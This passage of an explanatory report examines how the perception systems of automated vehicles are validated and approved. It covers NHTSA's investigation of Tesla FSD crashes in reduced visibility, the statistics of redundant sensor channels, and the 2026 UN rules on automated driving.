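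The argument for removing sensors has some force. A car that brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle will have more false alarms, and Uber switched off the Volvo's emergency braking in Tempe partly because two radars could interfere with each other. But removing a sensor does not remove the uncertainty about what is on the road. If the cameras show an empty road and the radar shows a vehicle 60 metres ahead, one of them is wrong. The car can slow down until it is clear which, whereas a car with only cameras would have no reason to slow down.

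Tesla's other argument rests on the size of its fleet. The company has posted that its cars drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) can therefore handle any strange situation safely, "no matter how rare". At that rate, the fleet drives over 200 million miles a day and matches the total mileage of Waymo's driverless record in less than a day and a half. Such a fleet will certainly encounter rare situations, but Tesla can learn from them only if its software detects them and engineers then find and label the recordings.

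Tesla also compares collision rates. Its *Article 39* reports 99 per cent fewer minor collisions during highway lane changes with FSD than in Teslas that people drive themselves. A driver must supervise this version of FSD, so the result describes the software and the driver together. It also covers all highway lane changes, most of them presumably in good visibility, so it can't show how well the cameras work in fog.

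A camera-only developer cannot multiply the failure rates of two sensor channels, so it has to show that its one channel is reliable enough alone. With supervised FSD, the driver is the second channel. But drivers also depend on visible light, so glare, fog and dust impair drivers and cameras alike. By Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning, the driver is a weaker backup in these conditions than on a clear day. A timely warning from the car would improve the driver's chances of avoiding a crash, and NHTSA's investigation is mainly about whether Tesla's cars give one.

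### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

When Tesla moved to cameras alone, it added a "degradation detection system" that is supposed to detect when the cameras cannot see well enough and alert the driver. NHTSA opened its investigation after four crashes in reduced visibility. It wanted to know how well FSD detects and responds to such conditions, whether there had been similar crashes, and what Tesla had changed.

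| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | Fatal crash in reduced visibility with FSD in use |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla submits its report of the crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts developing an update to the degradation detection system |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 requests for information |
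| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA extends the deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September |

The preliminary evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed it, lists nine crashes, including one that was fatal and one that caused an injury. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

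According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if the cars had received it. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In April 2025, Tesla said a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Even if that is true, processing cannot recover light that fog or dust has blocked.

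Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes in which FSD was in use. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. These limits also weaken Tesla's argument from fleet size, because a company that can't reliably find its crashes will have even more trouble finding perception errors that caused no crash.

The nine crashes are evidence of a type of failure, but they can't be used to calculate how often it happens, because nobody has published how many miles FSD has driven in glare, fog or dust. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those figures would not separate foggy miles from clear ones.

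NHTSA now estimates that its wider engineering analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency is examining six more incidents and has doubts about the updated degradation detection system as well as the original. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek (2026).

NHTSA's July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), resembles a request for a safety case. NHTSA asks which conditions the system cannot recognise, how far away it can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to issue an alert after the first sign of poor visibility. For two versions of the software that judges visibility, NHTSA also asks how many training and test examples contain fog, glare or dust, and how often the software was right and wrong. A good datasheet and test results broken down by data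 slice would already contain many of these answers.

NHTSA also asks about changes that made the warnings less noticeable or less frequent. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. The agency wants Tesla to explain such changes and to identify any missed detections it accepted to reduce false braking in poor visibility. SMIRK's developers faced the same trade-off, and their published results show how many pedestrians the system missed as a result.

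In one request, NHTSA asks for e-mails, tests and safety assessments related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but it does not show which cases the document covers. Radar passes through fog and dust and would probably have detected many of the vehicles that FSD missed, though the software would still have had to act on the signal.

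The request letter quotes Tesla's public claims and asks whether they are accurate. In one, Musk responded to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by saying that FSD "can operate in all conditions". If Tesla confirms this, it will have to explain the nine crashes. If Tesla names conditions that FSD cannot handle, those conditions limit the operational design domain, and the car needs a reliable way to recognise when they occur.

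NHTSA gave Tesla more time for eight of its answers, including those about "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the software changes (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The investigation was apparently still open on 5 December 2026, when 试驾备忘录 described it as current.

A degradation detection system that uses the same cameras is not an independent channel. If glare washes out a stopped truck so evenly that the image looks like an empty road, the truck-detection and visibility-checking software may both find nothing unusual. Radar would reveal the problem without having to recognise glare, because it would report an object that the cameras had missed.

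### What two channels can prove

Even without evidence that two tested channels fail independently, a developer can claim that a car responding to either one will miss an object no more often than the better channel does alone. In Mobileye's example, that upper limit is one error in 30,000 hours. Redundancy also protects against simple hardware faults, such as a broken camera, since the car can continue using the other channel.

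Any stronger claim depends on how many of one channel's failures the other shares. Suppose that the camera channel fails once in 30,000 hours, and that engineers check each failure to see whether radar and lidar missed the object too. The table shows what they could claim with 95 per cent confidence if they never found a shared failure:

| Camera failures checked | Share that could still be joint | Joint error at most once in | Driving needed |
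|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 47,000 hours | 90,000 hours |
| 30 | 9.5% | 315,000 hours | 900,000 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 3 million hours | 9 million hours |
| 90,000 | 0.003% | 900 million hours | 2.7 billion hours |

The first row shows roughly the amount of testing Mobileye proposes. That much testing could confirm each channel's failure rate but would provide almost no evidence that the rates can be multiplied. A large fleet could do the testing in the third row, since 9 million hours at 30 miles an hour is about as far as Waymo has driven without a driver. The last row requires as much driving as testing the whole system directly.

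Shared failures are also harder to find than failures of a single channel. Software can automatically flag a recording when only one channel misses an object, because the two outputs differ, but there is no such difference when both miss it. Engineers can't estimate the number of shared failures from these differences without assuming that the channels fail independently, which is what the test is supposed to establish. They therefore need a third source, such as people who search the recordings, or later images taken when the car is close enough to detect the object.

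Developers can make better use of limited driving by testing both channels together in the conditions most likely to defeat both, such as heavy rain at night or pedestrians who are mostly hidden. Weighting the joint failure rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs gives an estimate for all driving. Developers can also track less serious errors, such as detecting a pedestrian half a second late, which are more frequent and can show sooner whether the channels tend to fail together. Both methods can reveal a dangerous correlation between the channels' failures, but they can't rule one out in untested conditions.

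How the channels were developed matters too. In Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments, separate training data reduced the correlation more than a different network design did. If the same labellers overlooked half-hidden pedestrians in both channels' training data, both channels may learn to ignore such people. An assessor can check the training records for shared data, labels, maps and starting weights. Mobileye says a developer who updates one channel has to revalidate it only on a much smaller set of data, but an update can also change which situations the channel handles poorly. The developer then needs new evidence about shared failures, even if the channel's own failure rate has improved.

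Two channels also don't protect against errors in the software that uses their output. In both the Tempe crash and Waymo's flood incident, the car had detected the hazard but responded wrongly. The failure rate of this shared software adds to the joint failure rate of the channels. If the software makes one dangerous error in a million hours, the car's rate of dangerous errors is at least that high, however independent its sensors are.

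## What approval authorities accept: the UN rules on automated driving

NHTSA asked Tesla for its evidence on fog and glare only after cars had crashed. In Europe, Japan and many other places, a government authority must approve a new type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, so the authority can ask for such evidence beforehand. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, adopted rules that *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving.

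The Forum adopted two texts, which have the same technical requirements according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. Under UN Regulation No. 185, an authority in one country approves a vehicle type and the other participating countries recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 binds manufacturers only after a country writes it into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each participating country should start writing all or part of it into law, or explain in writing why it can't.

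Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent out the formal notice on 30 July, and countries have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote. The regulation covers cars, buses and lorries that perform the whole driving task themselves. Driver assistance, such as the supervised version of Tesla's FSD, comes under a different regulation.

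### What the manufacturer submits

A manufacturer has to provide:

- a safety management system for the whole life of the product, which auditors examine
- a safety case for the automated driving system
- results from simulation, test tracks and real roads, with evidence that the simulator and other test environments are credible
- arrangements for monitoring the vehicles in service and reporting problems, including a recorder for safety-related events.

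In March, Japan's representative told the Forum that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests. The session report appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), part of an online catalogue of the Forum's documents.

The provisions on testing focus on coverage, meaning how fully the test scenarios represent the situations the vehicle will meet. According to the provisions quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, the safety case must explain how the company chose its scenarios and give the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, also writes that miles driven do not count as evidence. That claim is stronger than the quoted paragraphs, which include real-world testing among the results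 that assessors consider together.

### The competent and careful driver

The vehicle must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, this is a general concept, and manufacturers should explain how they define and apply it. No one method would be presumed better than another.

A competent and careful driver is a stricter standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison, but nobody has a crash rate for such drivers. Manufacturers can instead ask which individual collisions such a driver could prevent. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* has chapters on how to define this driver's performance and calculate the boundary between preventable and unpreventable collisions.

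Whether a collision counts as preventable depends on the assumptions about the human driver. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out 55 metres ahead. A human driver who reacts in 1 second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared would stop after 49 metres, so the automated car would have to avoid the collision too. If the manufacturer assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the human driver would need 59 metres, and the same collision counts as unpreventable.

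A model like this also assumes that the driver notices the pedestrian. It specifies how quickly the car must react, but not how many pedestrians in a million the car's perception system may miss. The company has to derive that number itself, as it does under ISO/PAS 8800.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, consider "safer than a human driver" too superficial a test. One of their concerns is that total risk can fall while some risk shifts from one group of people to another. A fleet could halve deaths overall and still kill more road workers than human drivers do.

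### Following a perception test report

A hypothetical example shows how one piece of evidence could be used in the approval decision. A company wants to show that its robotaxi detects pedestrians on city streets.

1. The company divides its ODD into four levels of light, four kinds of weather, five pedestrian positions and five walking speeds, which makes 400 combinations. It sets a target of testing 95 per cent of them. It then runs 1,000 scenarios, which cover 390 combinations (97.5 per cent), and the car detects the pedestrian in time in 990 scenarios.
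2. The report goes into the safety case, in support of a claim that the car stops for pedestrians. The company adds its reasons for the chosen scenarios, measure and target.
3. The assessor judges whether the tests are suitable evidence, particularly in their "coverage, consistency, and relevance", and whether the simulation, track and road results together support the claim.
4. The assessor chooses some confirmatory tests.
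5. The authority grants or refuses approval for the vehicle type.
6. After approval, the company reports serious events promptly and wider trends at regular intervals.

The coverage figure in this report depends on which features the company listed. If the assessor asked the company to add five kinds of clothing, there would be 2,000 combinations. The same 1,000 scenarios could cover at most half of them, so coverage would fall from 97.5 per cent to 50 per cent or less without any change to the car. Assessors therefore have to judge the list of features as well as the percentage.

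Confirmatory tests also depend on what the assessor knows. Suppose all ten failures occurred among 33 scenarios with partly hidden pedestrians. If the assessor picks 20 scenarios at random from the same mix, the car has an 82 per cent chance of passing them all. If all 20 have partly hidden pedestrians, the chance is below 0.1 per cent. But if the report gives only the total of 990, the assessor has no reason to pick those scenarios.

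A European Commission proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would let the assessor run these tests in simulation. The tests should stay within what the simulation tools can do. If the assessor uses the company's own simulator and it makes half-hidden people too easy to detect, the confirmatory tests will repeat the error. Evidence of the simulator's credibility therefore matters for both the company's tests and the assessor's. The European Commission's research centre, the JRC, has written technical guidance with an appendix on assessing that credibility.

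In-service reporting gives the authority evidence the company did not select in advance, although much of it still comes from the company's own sensors. In October, the European Commission presented research on warning signs such as short following distances, using human driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs gives a score of 0.883 for following distance, which means the measure would rate a crash as riskier than a stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. As with closed lanes, though, a car would not record a near miss with a pedestrian it never detected.

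### What stays with the company

An older UN rule for automated lane keeping, Regulation No. 157, divides the documents into two parts. The manufacturer submits a formal package and keeps further analysis data, which it has to open for inspection. Companies will probably want a similar arrangement under Regulation 185, since images, labels and network weights are bulky and commercially valuable. An assessor can then see more than the report, but has to know what to ask for:

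| Statement in the report | What the assessor would need to check it |
|---|---|
| The car detected 99 per cent of pedestrians in time | Recordings of the misses, and a search for unlabelled people |
| The tests cover 97.5 per cent of combinations | The features that the company considered and left out |
| No test scenario influenced the training | The training record, including rejected models |
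| The simulator is realistic | All comparisons with real recordings, including unfavourable ones |
| The two sensor channels did not fail together | Raw recordings from both channels |

In October, a paper from Britain and its approval authority, the VCA, discussed approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, so that a supplier could sell the same system to several carmakers. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, this could avoid repeated assessments, but the supplier might withhold information and legal responsibility could become unclear.

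### Training data and software changes

The provisions that Foretellix quotes do not mention training data or network weights. Auditors can still ask about both when they examine the management system, but recent proposals suggest that some governments want more explicit rules.

The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system covering data, model development, validation, change control and monitoring. Auditors would examine the company's procedures. The proposal is meant to avoid special tests for AI products and a new approval for each model update. Under learning assurance, by contrast, EASA also asks for evidence about the individual network.

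The Dutch approach would suit companies that update their software every few weeks, but good procedures do not show that a particular update is safe. For example, an auditor might have approved Waymo's general update procedure without examining the interaction that caused the school-bus fault. UN Regulation No. 156 already requires a management system for software updates, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working party on automated vehicles adopted amendments to the regulation in September.

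Japan is concerned about end-to-end systems, in which a single model does everything from perception to decisions. It wants the drafting group to identify the problems, discuss possible requirements and then amend the text. An end-to-end model may not produce a list of objects, in which case the company has no detection rate to report and the assessor has to judge perception from how the car drives.

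*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has set the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since August 2022. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use relevant and sufficiently representative data. This requirement applies to vehicles only indirectly, through the European Commission, which has to take it into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Carmakers' duties on training data therefore depend on whether and how the Commission does so.

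### Approval in Britain and self-certification in the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires authorisation before a vehicle may drive itself on roads. Ministers must publish safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. The Act makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold relevant information, which helps assessors who do not know which information to request.

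American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates defects afterwards. Its main source of evidence is the crash reports that companies must file. From June to December 2025, it received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Between June 2025 and July 2026, its follow-up with companies contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls.

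The United States voted for the UN rules, but adopting them would be difficult because American law requires safety standards to be objective. A manufacturer must be able to establish for itself that a vehicle complies, whereas under the UN rules an assessor decides whether coverage is "reasonable". In March, NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving.

### Whether assessors can challenge a safety case

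Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that comparison with a human driver is not enough without objective criteria. It also warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless someone independent evaluates them. The UN rules provide for an assessor, so this warning applies to them only if the assessor lacks the data or skill to disagree with the company.

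Regulation 185 has a paragraph on the competence of approval authorities. In reply to a question from Switzerland, Britain's representative said that it does not apply to authorities that only recognise another country's approval. A manufacturer could therefore apply to the least demanding authority, and countries with more experienced assessors would have to recognise the result. In September, Britain also listed requirements in the Regulation that have no matching assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. An assessor who finds a weakness under one of the unmatched requirements may have little guidance on how to judge it. The Forum received a guidance document in November, and the group responsible for amendments meets in The Hague from 7 December.

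A fixed test would need less skill and no access to the company's data. In a Consumer Reports survey, 59 per cent of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles, and another 20 per cent somewhat supported one. An eye test works for people because their eyes and brains are much alike, so someone who can read small letters can also see a child in the road. A neural network that passes a similar test might still miss the child. If the test is public, a developer can add near copies of its scenes to the training data until the network passes. Even if the test used 100 secret scenarios drawn at random from normal driving, a network with a perfect score could still have a failure rate of about 3 per cent.

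Defenders of safety cases can therefore fairly reply that an unsafe car would pass a fixed test more easily than a safety-case assessment. The AAMVA (2026), which represents American motor vehicle administrators, also prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones. But this argument does not help an assessor who sees only a favourable summary.

Authorities can use fixed tests as a minimum and the safety case for everything else. China is taking a similar approach. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that the country's planned national standard adds standardised scenarios to the UN rules' mix of testing methods. Even an inexperienced authority could run these scenarios and compare companies. For less predictable tests, assessors need scenarios from outside the company. In September, the UN working party set up a task force on exchanging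 information about scenarios. If countries contributed cases from crashes and recalls, such as a pickup towed backwards at an angle, an assessor could test for failures that the applicant had not thought of.
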